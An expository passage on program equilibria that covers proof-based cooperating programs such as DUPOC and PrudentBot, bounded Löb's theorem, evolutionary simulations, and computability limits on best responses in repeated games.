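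The bounded theorem also applies to several variations on DUPOC. CIMCIC(k) needs only to prove that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. A proof that two copies both cooperate is easily extended to a proof of each one's condition. Such a proof would therefore make both cooperate, and the bounded theorem then implies that they do. CIMCIC and DUPOC cooperate with each other for the same reason. Another variant makes random choices. If it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, it cooperates with probability q. With q = 0.95, two copies both cooperate at least 90% of the time, or 90.25% if their random choices are independent.

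Even specialists can get these results wrong. DIMCID(k) defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues give its cooperation with "always C" as an easy example, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large k it defects against every program. The condition "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is logically the same as "I defect or my opponent defects", so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the condition and make DIMCID defect. Its defection is therefore self-fulfilling and doesn't depend on what the opponent does.

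Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations could use similar reasoning. Two companies would each adopt a policy of cooperating once convinced that the other will, and then inspect each other's rules and staff. They would sign a statement that cites the inspections and predicts that both will cooperate. Each company's policy would make the prediction come true, even though nothing would enforce the statement as a contract. This is an analogy, not a consequence of the theorem. Company policies are much less precise than source code, and Barasz and colleagues warn that applying their results to governments and corporations would not be straightforward.

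### A fixed proof system

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they left the question open. An argument from the apparent symmetry between the two programs might fail, because the proof system might not treat the symbols C and D alike. A statement could have a short proof while the same statement with C and D swapped had only a long one.

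Duclaux and colleagues remove this obstacle by specifying the proof system exactly. They use PA with two extra symbols for the actions and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. They measure the length of a proof by the number of symbols in it. The outcome then follows in four steps.

1. Exchanging the two action symbols throughout a proof produces another proof of the same length, because the axioms and rules treat them alike.
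2. DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it. Exchanging the actions everywhere, including in the programs, turns this into the statement that DUPOC defects against CUPOD, which is what CUPOD tries to prove. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. Soundness rules this out, because DUPOC never cooperates with a defector.
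4. So both searches fail. DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the value of k.

In the running example, DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0. Each program searched for a proof of a true statement, but neither statement has a proof of at most k symbols.

Step 2 depends on how sentences refer to programs. A sentence normally refers to a program by its code number, which does not change when the action symbols are exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues instead refer to each program by an expression that contains the action symbols, so that exchanging them turns the name of DUPOC into the name of CUPOD. Their answer is for a system built to have this symmetry, and the outcome could in principle be different in a system that lacks it.

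They also wrote all their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and took around two months. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and language models from Anthropic's Claude family wrote most of the code. Lean's *kernel*, the small part of the software that checks proofs, verified every theorem, so the proofs' validity doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote them.

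The kernel cannot check that the definitions mean what the researchers intended. To check that, a reader has to examine ten definitions and trust the existing library of mathematical logic they build on. About 96,000 of the lines prove a single fact, that the system can verify its own proofs without making them too much longer. Critch and colleagues had assumed a stronger version of this fact, but the weaker version is enough for the bounded form of Löb's theorem. In this system, the cooperation between two copies of DUPOC therefore no longer rests on an assumption.

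### When a search has to be shown to fail

For some pairs of programs, Duclaux and colleagues could not determine the outcome. One such pair is DUPOC(k) and a program here called the CUPOD troll. The troll searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent is CUPOD(k), defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Against DUPOC(k) this search fails, so the troll cooperates. DUPOC(k) cooperates only if it can prove within k symbols that the troll will cooperate, which requires proving that the troll's search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing.

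The system can always prove that a failed search fails by listing every possible proof and checking each one, but that takes far more than k symbols. A shorter proof may exist in a particular case, but not in every case. Suppose a program playing against its own copy looks for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the system would have proved something false. So it defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure within k symbols, the program would have found a proof that it defects, contradicting the fact that its search failed.

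The answer in the troll's case depends on an unsolved problem in logic. Once a formal system has proved a contradiction, it can prove anything in a few more lines, so a proof that a search through proofs of up to k symbols fails is almost a proof that the system contains no contradiction of about that length. A proof that there is no contradiction of up to n symbols must itself have at least n^c symbols, for some positive number c. Logicians don't know whether a proof of about n symbols is possible, but it would be if DUPOC could find the proof it needs.

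Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, including each program's pairing with its own copy. The other nine outcomes depend on whether a proof is short enough to find. Duclaux and colleagues prove what happens in either case, and by default they report the outcome in which the proof is too long.

PrudentBot runs into the same difficulty. The version without limits can use the stronger system PA+1 to prove that an opponent's search fails. A program with a single limit k for all its searches cannot do this, because its opponent's searches are as long as its own. Duclaux and colleagues construct a bounded PrudentBot, which answers another open question from Critch and colleagues. It still defects against "always C", but it cooperates with DUPOC and with its own copy only if the proofs of failure are short enough. By default, both pairs end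 in mutual defection. A limit on proof length may therefore remove what made PrudentBot attractive, its ability to exploit unconditional cooperators without losing the cooperation of others.

### Which programs a population ends up with

Two copies of DUPOC are an equilibrium, but so are two copies of "always D". To find out which is more likely, Duclaux and colleagues took eight programs and had every pair play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Four of the programs were "always C", "always D", DUPOC and CUPOD. The other four run the opponent against fixed test programs:

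- TitForTatBot runs the opponent against "always C" and copies the result.
- DBot runs the opponent against "always D" and does the opposite.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both "always C" and "always D".
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with "always D". Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with "always C" or with a program that copies what the opponent does to it.

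This game has 21 *extreme equilibria*, the corner points from which one can construct all the others by mixing. They form three groups:

| Group | Extreme equilibria | Programs used | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | DUPOC, alone or with "always C", TitForTatBot or both | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | "Always C" (1/2), OBot (1/3), EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 1.5 |
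| Full defection | 4 | "Always D", alone or with OBot | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DUPOC with probability at least 1/9, because DUPOC is needed to deter defection. Suppose a player submits "always C" with probability 2/3 and DUPOC with probability 1/3. An opponent who submits "always D" gets 3 against "always C" and 0 against DUPOC, an average of 2, which is no better than cooperating. If DUPOC were any less likely, "always D" would do better. TitForTatBot also defects against "always D", so it can take some of DUPOC's probability, but not all of it, because OBot exploits TitForTatBot.

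Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which a program becomes more common whenever it earns more than the average. They started 1,000 populations with random proportions of the eight programs, and all 1,000 reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, DUPOC, "always C" and TitForTatBot all survived. These three always cooperate with each other, so once the others have gone, none of them has an advantage. DUPOC survived in every population, with a final share between 15% and 100%.

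This result depends somewhat on which programs are included. Removing CUPOD made no difference. Adding the CUPOD troll and a similar DUPOC troll, which defects only against DUPOC, lowered the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. The DUPOC troll cooperates even with "always D", which gets 3 from it while DUPOC gets 0, so DUPOC can become rare and recover only very slowly. Adding CIMCIC and another program that reasons about implications as well restored cooperation in all the populations, because the DUPOC troll does not recognise CIMCIC.

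The outcomes of two pairings among the original eight programs depend on the open question about proof length. If the proofs are short enough to find, 95.9% of the populations reach full cooperation and the rest remain at full defection.

DUPOC paired with its own copy is an equilibrium whatever programs the library contains, because no program can earn more than 2 against DUPOC. But the library does affect how often populations reach cooperation, and the tests cover only four overlapping sets of programs, all of which include DUPOC. A library with more trolls could give quite different results. The simulations also start with some DUPOC in every population and do not lower a program's payoff for the computation it uses to search for proofs. They therefore do not show how such a program would first become established or whether its benefits would justify that computation.

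### Do proving and simulating programs cooperate with each other?

Players who write their programs separately might choose different methods. One might submit DUPOC and the other might submit the grounded program, which occasionally cooperates at once and otherwise copies its opponent. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that these two programs cooperate.

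If there is a proof that the grounded program cooperates, DUPOC finds it and cooperates. The grounded program then cooperates too, whether it acts immediately or copies DUPOC. A proof that the grounded program cooperates would therefore lead it to cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The argument for CIMCIC is shorter and doesn't need Löb's theorem. The grounded program never defects against a cooperator, so "if I cooperate, my opponent does too" follows directly from the grounded program's text.

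PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the grounded program. It requires a proof that its opponent defects against "always D", but the grounded program cooperates with "always D" with probability ε. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires only that the opponent defect against "always D" with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. For example, if ε = 0.05, they cooperate when θ = 0.95, but PrudentBot defects when θ = 0.99.

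With this change, any two of DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the grounded program cooperate and form an equilibrium, as long as ε is small enough to deter defection. MIRROR and these four defect against each other, except that the grounded program still cooperates with probability ε. So players who want to cooperate but haven't agreed on a program have a much better chance of doing so with one of these four than with a program that compares texts.

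Oesterheld mostly sets aside limits on proof length, but they matter for PrudentBot. When proof length is limited, its cooperation with DUPOC depends on the open question about consistency proofs. His results also don't extend to every program that simulates its opponent. DBot and EBot both run their opponents and cooperate with DUPOC, but DUPOC has to prove that a search fails before it can cooperate with them. Duclaux and colleagues report that DUPOC defects by default.

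### The cost of searching for a proof

The time it takes to find a proof by checking every text in order grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Even with a two-symbol alphabet, there are about 10^30 texts of 100 symbols, and a proof about another program would be much longer than 100 symbols. The grounded program needs far less computation. Oesterheld has made this strong practical argument for simulation.

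Critch and colleagues answer that the programs don't have to search for proofs in alphabetical order. The bounded version of Löb's theorem holds for any search order, so a programmer could have DUPOC try the known proof of mutual cooperation first. Two such programs would finish in a fraction of a second, because checking a proof is much faster than finding one. But the details of the proof depend on how each program is written, so the more the programs are allowed to differ, the more they have to search. Simulation has no comparable problem with unfamiliar code.

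Critch and colleagues conjecture that two copies of DUPOC with a well-designed search could run on an ordinary computer and cooperate, and they pose this as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues consider running the searches impractical and instead determine what the programs do by proving theorems about them.

The theorems guarantee that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate when k is above some threshold, but neither group calculates that threshold, which a player would need to know. Below it, both programs may stop searching too early and defect.

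## What no algorithm can decide about programs that play games

DUPOC stops searching once it has checked every proof up to its limit, even against an opponent that would have cooperated. A higher limit or a cleverer method would settle more cases. But no program can correctly predict what every other program does, because a program can include the prediction method in its own code and do the opposite of the prediction.

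### A program that does the opposite

A program, here called the contrarian, reads a text, runs that text with the same text as input, and then takes the opposite of the action that the run returns. It is the extra strategy from Wärneryd's argument, written as a program.

When the contrarian reads its own text, it runs forever, as two copiers do. It never returns an action, so it never contradicts itself.

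A language in which every program halts does not allow this escape. Suppose such a language could express an interpreter for all its own programs. Writing the contrarian would then take only the interpreter, a way to use one text twice, and a way to exchange C and D. The contrarian would be a program in the language, so it would halt on its own text. If it cooperated, the copy it ran must have defected, and if it defected, the copy must have cooperated. But the copy is the same program with the same input. So no such language can express its own interpreter. (Reflective oracles, which the next section covers, avoid the contradiction by answering some questions at random.)

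The players therefore have to choose between a language in which a program can run any opponent, but some programs never halt, and a language in which every program halts, but no program can run every opponent. A language of the second kind can still contain an interpreter for a smaller language. For example, a program in a language with loops of fixed length can run any of Tennenholtz's loop-free programs, but not every program in its own language.

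### Halting and Rice's theorem

If the language allows programs that never halt, a referee might want to reject them in advance. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. This question is called the *halting problem*.

Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program halts on a given input. One could then write a program D that reads the text of a program x and uses H to check whether x halts when given its own text as input. D runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. Given its own text, D halts exactly if H answers that it doesn't, so H is wrong about at least one program.

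An observer can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but if the program runs forever, the observer may never be able to safely conclude that it will.

Tennenholtz notes that if the language has loops, players would have to submit programs that eventually choose an action whatever the others submit, and he considers this straightforward. However, no algorithm can check whether every program meets this requirement. A referee could accept only programs that come with a proof that they halt. If the proofs are sound, the accepted programs all halt, so none of them can be an interpreter for all the others.

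In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. *Rice's theorem* covers any property that some programs have and others lack, if the property depends only on what a program returns for each input. No algorithm can decide such a property for every program in a general-purpose language.

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it cooperates with "always D". Given any program M, we can write a new program that runs M, ignores the result and then cooperates. The new program cooperates with "always D" if M halts, and otherwise never acts. An algorithm that could test every program for this property could therefore also decide whether any program halts, which is impossible. The same method works for other properties, with a different final step.

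The theorem does not cover properties of the text, such as being identical to MIRROR or containing no loops, or running time. One can check whether a program acts within 1,000 steps on a given input by running it for 1,000 steps. The theorem also permits tests that work for many programs and sometimes return no verdict. For example, FairBot's proof search is right whenever it finds a proof, and Nakayama's test for kin recognises an infinite family of programs by their texts. One can always extend such a test to cover a case it missed, but the extended test will still miss others.

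### Choosing a reply to a known program

Rice's theorem still matters in a game where every submitted program halts. Players can run the submitted programs, but a player choosing what to submit has infinitely many texts to consider, which is enough for the halting problem to arise again.

Let M be any program, with its input fixed. Suppose player 2 submits a program that runs M for n steps for each number n in the text of player 1's program. It cooperates if M halts in any of these runs and defects otherwise. Player 2's program always halts, because the text of player 1's program contains only finitely many numbers.

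If M halts after 5,000 steps, player 1 can submit "defect" with the number 5,000 in a comment. Player 2's program then cooperates and player 1 gets 3. If M never halts, no number makes player 2's program cooperate, and player 1 can get at most 1. An algorithm that computed the best payoff available against any given program would therefore solve the halting problem. So would an algorithm that estimated this payoff with an error always less than 1.

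No algorithm can check whether two given programs are an equilibrium, either. Suppose player 1 submits "always D" with no numbers in it, and player 2 submits the same program as before. Both players get 1, and player 2 cannot do better against "always D". Player 1 can do better only by adding a number that makes player 2's program cooperate. Such a number exists exactly when M halts, so the pair is an equilibrium if and only if M never halts.

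A best response exists here whether or not M halts, and is a very short program, but the player has no general method for finding it.

The same difficulty arises in a repeated game, even if the player can submit only a plan of moves and the opponent never reads its text. Suppose the players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma forever and care about their long-run average payoff per round, so that no finite number of rounds matters. The opponent responds to the player's first move as follows:

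- If the player opens with D, the opponent cooperates from round 2 until the player defects again, and then defects forever. The player can average 2 by cooperating from round 2 on.
- If the player opens with C, the opponent runs M for t steps in round t. It defects until M has halted and cooperates in every round after that. The player does best by always defecting from round 2 on.

| Opening move | Best average if M halts | Best average if M never halts |
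|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 |

No algorithm can choose the right opening against every opponent of this kind, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Each single opponent still has a simple best response.

### Opponents with no computable best response

A stronger claim is that a single opponent, itself a program, can have a best response that no program can carry out. Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved this for the infinitely repeated game with long-run average payoffs. She also found a program against which no best response exists. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, construct opponents of both kinds for many games.

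One opponent program has no best response because it rewards a player for waiting longer to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it defects until the player first defects, in round t. After that it cooperates except in every (t + 1)th round. A player who always defects from round t onward earns a long-run average of 3 − 2/(t + 1) per round, which is 2 for t = 1, 2.8 for t = 9 and 2.98 for t = 99. Waiting one more round always raises this average, but a player who never defects gets 0.

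The opponent with an uncomputable best response sets tests. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. In round 2^t, the player faces a test about program t:

- If program t cooperates when it reads its own text, the player must defect.
- If program t defects when it reads its own text, the player must cooperate.
- If program t does neither, for example because it never halts, both actions pass.

The opponent can set a test without first computing the right answer. It records the player's action and runs program t a little further in each later round. If it finds that the player failed any test, it defects forever. In the rounds between tests, it cooperates as long as the player does.

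A player who passes every test and cooperates in the ordinary rounds averages 2, the most anyone can get from this opponent. The tests are too rare to affect the average, with only 19 in the first million rounds.

Suppose a player's program could pass all the tests. We could use it to write a second program that reads the text of program t and returns the action the player takes in round 2^t. This second program always halts, and it has its own number, k. Given its own text, it returns the player's action in round 2^k, but the player must take the opposite action to pass test k. Every program therefore fails some test, and the opponent eventually discovers the failure, so no program can average more than 1.

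Knoblauch's result left open whether a rational player would ever choose such an opponent. Dargaj and Simonsen prove that their tester and its uncomputable best response form a Nash equilibrium in which both players average 2. But no program can play that best response, so if both players have to submit programs, a player who submits the tester gives up any chance of lasting cooperation.

For long-run averages, Dargaj and Simonsen also establish exactly which two-player games allow a computable opponent strategy that has a best response but no computable one. They are the games in which the player's highest payoff in the base game is more than the opponent can hold the player to by sticking to one action. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition, since the two payoffs are 3 and 1. Rock-Paper-Scissors does not meet it, because every action has a reply that beats it, so a player can compute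 the opponent's next move and win every round. The opponent's strategy can also be part of an equilibrium only if the player has at least two actions and some equilibrium of the repeated game gives the player more than the opponent can hold the player to with one fixed action.

Zame and Nachbar (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, study repeated games in which players value later payoffs less than earlier ones. They prove that in a large class of these games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a Turing machine can play some strategies to which no Turing machine can play a best response. According to Dargaj and Simonsen, these strategies belong to equilibria that remain equilibria after any sequence of moves. Zame and Nachbar's conditions on the game are sufficient, but they conjectured that the conditions were not necessary.

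### Getting close to the best response

Discounting makes it possible to compute a nearly optimal response. Suppose each round counts δ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor δ is less than 1. The rounds after round N then carry a fraction δ^N of the total weight, so in the running example they can change the weighted average payoff by at most 3δ^N.

If δ = 0.9, the rounds after the 55th can change the average payoff by less than 0.01. A player who has the opponent's program can try every sequence of 55 moves against it and choose the best. The search covers about 36 quadrillion sequences, but it ends, and the result is within 0.01 of the best possible payoff. This method works against any program that always returns a move.

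It does not produce an exact best response, because a program may be unable to recognize when two moves are tied. If one move is better, searching far enough ahead will eventually show it, but if they are equally good, the program may never be able to rule out a difference further ahead.

The method also depends on how patient the player is. At δ = 0.99 the player has to look 568 rounds ahead, and the number grows without limit as δ approaches 1. *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, by Fortnow and Whang, studies players who use a single strategy as δ approaches 1, and players who care about the long-run average. Using payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, they construct an opponent to which a best response exists, but no program gets within ε of the best payoff against it, for any ε below 1.

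The time this opponent needs in each round grows only as a power of the number of rounds played. Fortnow and Whang allow the program a grace period, which excuses early mistakes that the opponent punishes forever. After the grace period, they compare the program only with strategies that would have made the same opening moves, but it still falls short.

### Rational players with rational opponents

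A player might want a single program that, given any opponent's text, plays a best response to the action that opponent will take. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "always D" does this. In other games, there may be no such program.

In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. No procedure can always best respond to the opponent's action in this game. Nachbar (1996) discusses this problem in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, in a form he credits to Binmore. If such a procedure existed, both players could use it, and their actions would be best responses to each other and therefore an equilibrium. But Matching Pennies has no equilibrium in fixed actions. Nachbar adds that allowing players to randomise does not help.

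In *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, Canning (1992) assumes that both players use algorithms and that the algorithms are common knowledge. Players can then act rationally if they face only a natural subset of solvable games and only opponents who also use rational algorithms, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Many other collections of games and opponents also allow rational play, but each requires its own algorithm, so no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

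In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same option, but one prefers a and the other prefers b. If all players use procedures that settle on a, then settling on a is a best response, and the same is true of b. But a player from a group that settles on a fails to match one from a group that settles on b. Nachbar points out that each of Canning's collections has a built-in rule for choosing among equilibria. Canning's result therefore shows that computable players can be rational together, but it does not explain how they come to share a rule.

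### Winning strategies that no program can follow

The computer scientist Michael Rabin had found in 1957 that a player can have a winning strategy that no program can play. Tashiro (1997), in *Computational Playability of Backward-Induction Solutions and Nash Equilibria*, describes his game, which has three moves:

1. Player 1 chooses a whole number x.
2. Player 2 sees x and chooses a whole number y.
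3. Player 1 sees both and chooses a whole number z.

A fixed program h takes a number and returns a number. Player 1 wins if h(z) = x + y, and player 2 wins otherwise. Anyone can check who won by running h once on z.

Player 2 is certain to win if x + y is a safe number, meaning one that h never produces. Rabin chose h so that there are infinitely many safe numbers, but no program can list infinitely many of them without also listing some that are not safe. Whatever x is, some larger number is safe, so player 2 has a winning strategy. If a program could play that strategy, running it on x = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and adding each x to the program's reply y, would list infinitely many safe numbers and no others, which contradicts the choice of h.

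Tashiro's own game has only two moves. Player 1 chooses a number x, then player 2 sees x and chooses a number y. Each player tries to make their own payoff as small as possible. Player 2's payoff is x if y encodes a complete record of program x halting on its own text, and x + y + 1 otherwise. A computer can calculate this payoff by checking step by step whether y encodes such a record.

The usual way to solve such a game is *backward induction*, which finds player 2's best reply to every x and then player 1's best choice given those replies. If program x halts on its own text, player 2's best reply is a record of the computation; otherwise it is 0, for a payoff of x + 1. A program that always found the best reply would solve the halting problem, since one could check whether its reply was a record. So a backward-induction strategy exists, but it is not computable.

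Tashiro contrasts this with Nash equilibria, which an algorithm can recognise. One equilibrium is x = 0, y = 0. In any other, each number encodes a record of the other's program halting on its own text. But Nash equilibrium has an advantage in this comparison, because Tashiro defines it here for pairs of numbers, while backward induction requires a reply to every number that player 1 might choose.

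Both games need infinitely many actions. With finitely many actions and a fixed number of moves, a program could find the solution by trying everything. A program game built on the Prisoner's Dilemma has only two actions, but the players choose from infinitely many programs.

### Restricting the programs

The players can avoid these difficulties by agreeing on a weaker language. In a two-player game in Tennenholtz's loop-free language, a player can find a best response by comparing two options. The player can copy the opponent's text, or submit a different text that plays the best reply to the opponent's action when the texts differ. But cooperation then depends on the texts matching exactly.

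For repeated games, many theorists have used *finite automata*, which have a fixed number of internal states. An automaton's state determines its action, and the opponent's action determines its next state. Zame and Nachbar note that every automaton has a best response that another automaton can play, and that a Turing machine can always find one. But there may be no automaton that can find one, so a player may need a more powerful machine to choose a strategy than to play it.

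A player who doesn't know which automaton the opponent uses can take a very long time to find a good response. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that works like a combination lock. It defects until the player has made a particular sequence of moves, and then cooperates for as long as the player defects. An automaton with 31 states can require a sequence of 30 moves. For any strategy the player uses, some lock of this size stays closed for the first 2^30 (over a billion) moves. In Matching Pennies, the number of rounds needed grows only as a power of the number of states, because an opponent there has no way to reward or punish particular moves.

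Using automata can also change which outcomes are equilibria. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) assumes that players first maximise their average payoff and then, among equally good machines, prefer the one with the fewest states. Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein showed that this preference rules out some of the feasible, individually rational payoffs that a folk theorem would allow, as recounted in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014).

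Automata can also read each other's code in a single-round game. Vartiainen (2007), in *Program equilibria and complexity*, finds that Matching Pennies has no program equilibrium if larger machines cost nothing. For any finite set of machines, another machine beats them all. Even a player who randomises over infinitely many machines must put nearly all the probability on finitely many, so the other player can win almost every time. Both players can't do this at once, so no equilibrium exists. If the cost of a machine grows without limit with its size, only finitely many machines are worth submitting, and an equilibrium exists. Vartiainen also states, without proof, that as the cost is scaled down towards zero, both players' payoffs in Matching Pennies approach −1, which is as bad as losing every time. This would mean that the players incur high machine costs in trying to outdo each other.

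Another remedy is to allow any program but stop it after K steps and play a default action if it hasn't chosen one. Every outcome is then computable. If programs read texts one symbol at a time, they can't get past the first K symbols, so they can distinguish only finitely many texts. A player could in principle find a best response by trying them all, although even with a two-symbol alphabet there are about 2^K.

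The contrarian is still a problem when programs have a time limit. Suppose a program could predict, in well under K steps, what any program limited to K steps does when given its own text. A contrarian could run this predictor on itself and do the opposite of the prediction, all within K steps. So no program can reliably predict every program that has as much time as it does. Bounded PrudentBot has a similar problem when it must prove that an opponent's equally long search will fail.

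### Charging for computing time

A fixed limit treats a program that takes K steps quite differently from one that takes K + 1. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) instead lets players submit any Turing machine and multiplies each player's payoff by δ^t, where t is the number of steps the player's own program takes. He suggests a δ of about 1 − 10^−12 for computers of the time. A billion steps then reduce a player's payoff by 0.1%, and a trillion steps reduce it by 63%.

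A program that never halts earns 0. If its opponent halts, the opponent gets the highest payoff its action could earn, reduced according to how long the opponent computed. Payoffs in the base game can't be negative, because otherwise a player facing a loss could shrink it by wasting time.

The equilibrium programs check whether the opponent's text has the agreed form. If it does, they carry out the agreement. If it doesn't, they run the opponent's program and then choose the action that gives its author the lowest payoff. This punishment can be harsher than Tennenholtz's. In the Battle of the Sexes, Tennenholtz's program holds a deviator to 2/3 by randomising. Fortnow's program runs the deviator's program first and then chooses a different action, so the deviator gets 0. If the deviator's program tries to run the punishing program in return, the two run each other endlessly and the deviator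 also gets 0.

Fortnow uses this punishment to prove a folk theorem that includes correlated play. For δ close enough to 1, the players can get as close as they like to the agreed payoffs.

Letting a program run its opponent also creates equilibria in games that otherwise have none. Suppose two players each name a whole number. The player with the larger number gets 100, and if they tie, each gets 50. This game has no Nash equilibrium, because a player can always gain by naming a larger number, and it has none in Tennenholtz's language either. In Fortnow's model, each player can submit a program that names 1 if the text of the opponent's program has the agreed form. Otherwise, it runs that program and names a number one larger than its output. Each player gets almost 50, and anyone who deviates gets 0.

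Charging for time also rules out some agreements, because a player who gains nothing from reading the other program won't pay to read it. Fortnow gives this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

If computation time did not reduce payoffs, the players could agree on average payoffs of 1 and 3, for example by tossing a shared coin to choose between Up with Left and Down with Right. But player 1 can get 1 by playing Up immediately, and any computation would reduce that payoff. Player 2 then does best with Left, so the agreement breaks down.

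Reducing a player's payoff as its program runs longer does limit how much computation is worthwhile. In the running example, a player who defects at once gets almost 1. A program that takes more than about 1.1 trillion steps gets less than that, even if its payoff before the reduction is 3, so it is never a best response.

Even so, best-response payoffs remain uncomputable under Fortnow's main rule. The opponent described earlier runs M for as many steps as a number in a comment in the player's program. The player's program defects at once without reading the comment, so running M reduces only the opponent's payoff, however large the number is. Fortnow mentions a variant in which both programs' running times reduce both payoffs. Under that rule, a number large enough for M to halt is worth including only if M halts within about 1.1 trillion steps more than the opponent would otherwise have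 taken, which one can check by running M. Fortnow prefers the main rule because he does not want to punish a player for the other program's slowness.

### Real computers are finite

One might object that none of these results applies to real machines, which have finite memory. A computer with B bits of memory has at most 2^B possible states, so a deterministic program running on it without outside input must either halt or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. One can therefore decide whether the program halts by running it for 2^B steps.

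This is correct but rarely useful. A computer with only 100 bits of memory that takes a billion steps per second could need 40 trillion years to go through its states. The results about limited programs also hold in a finite form. The combination lock with just 31 states can still take a billion moves to open. These are worst cases, though, and a player who faces ordinary opponents may do well without a method that works against every opponent.

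Chess is finite too, so an exhaustive search would find perfect play, but no person or computer can complete one. Fortnow imagines paying 100 for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss, with a charge for computing time. If there is no fast way to play perfectly, a program that searched every line of play would earn less than one that resigned at once, so perfect play would not be an equilibrium. He expects equilibrium programs to search a few moves ahead along promising lines, estimate who is winning, and stop when further search is no longer worth the charge. He does not prove this, and he thinks describing such an equilibrium exactly would be extremely difficult, if possible at all.

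## Predicting a program from its behaviour

A player may know that the opponent is a program without being able to read it, as was the case for entrants in Axelrod's tournaments. In a repeated game, the player can use the opponent's earlier moves as evidence about which program it is, but in a single round there are no earlier moves to use.

### Bayesian prediction over a list of programs

A Bayesian player starts with a *prior*, which gives each program a probability of being the opponent's. After each move, the player multiplies every program's probability by the chance that the program would have made that move, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the programs don't randomise, this removes every program that would have moved differently.

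The list can include every program in the language. There are infinitely many, but their probabilities can add up to 1 if they shrink fast enough, for example 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A common choice, the Solomonoff prior, gives a program the weight 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description, so simpler programs start out more likely.

Suppose that the true program has prior probability w, which may be tiny, that no program randomises, and that the player always predicts the move that the remaining programs make more likely. Each wrong prediction rules out programs holding at least half of the remaining probability, but never the true program. After m wrong predictions, at most 2^−m of the original probability is left. This still includes the true program's w, so m cannot exceed log₂(1/w). An opponent whose program has a prior probability of one in a million can cause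 at most 19 wrong predictions, however long the game lasts.

Accurate predictions don't always identify the program. A program that always cooperates and one that cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever, behave identically towards a player who never defects. That player can predict every move correctly without learning how the program would have responded to a defection.

### The grain of truth

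The player also acts on their beliefs, and the opponent is trying to predict those actions. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied infinitely repeated games in which every player knows their own payoffs, holds beliefs about the others' strategies and plays a best response to those beliefs. They proved that if the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, the players eventually predict each other accurately and play approximately a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. A sufficient condition is that each player's prior gives the others' true strategies positive probability, called a *grain of truth*.

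The theorem does not predict which of a repeated game's many equilibria the players will reach.

The condition is hard to meet because each player's true strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs. The players therefore need a list of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about which strategies on the list the other players are using. Finding a reasonably large list with this property is the *grain-of-truth problem*.

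A small list of programs can contain a best response to any belief about which of them the opponent uses. One that Kalai and Lehrer discussed has, for each round t, a program that cooperates before round t and defects from then on, but switches to permanent defection earlier if either player defects. It also includes a program that never defects first. For example, a patient player who expects the opponent to start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9. Two players using programs from this list either cooperate forever or, from some round on, both defect forever.

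Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that once Tit for Tat is added to this list, a player's best plan may not be on it. Suppose each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and a player thinks the opponent is equally likely to be Tit for Tat or "always D". The best plan is to defect in round 1 and, if the opponent cooperated, to cooperate from round 2 on, accepting one round of retaliation. This earns an average total of 14.6, compared with 14.5 for cooperating at the start. No program on the list follows this plan, because Tit for Tat never defects first and the others never return to cooperation. An opponent whose prior covers only the list therefore gives this player's strategy zero probability.

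### Why the list of all programs is not enough

Extending the list to all strategies or to all programs does not solve the problem. The set of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each strategy a positive probability. The set of all programs is countable, but it does not contain the best responses.

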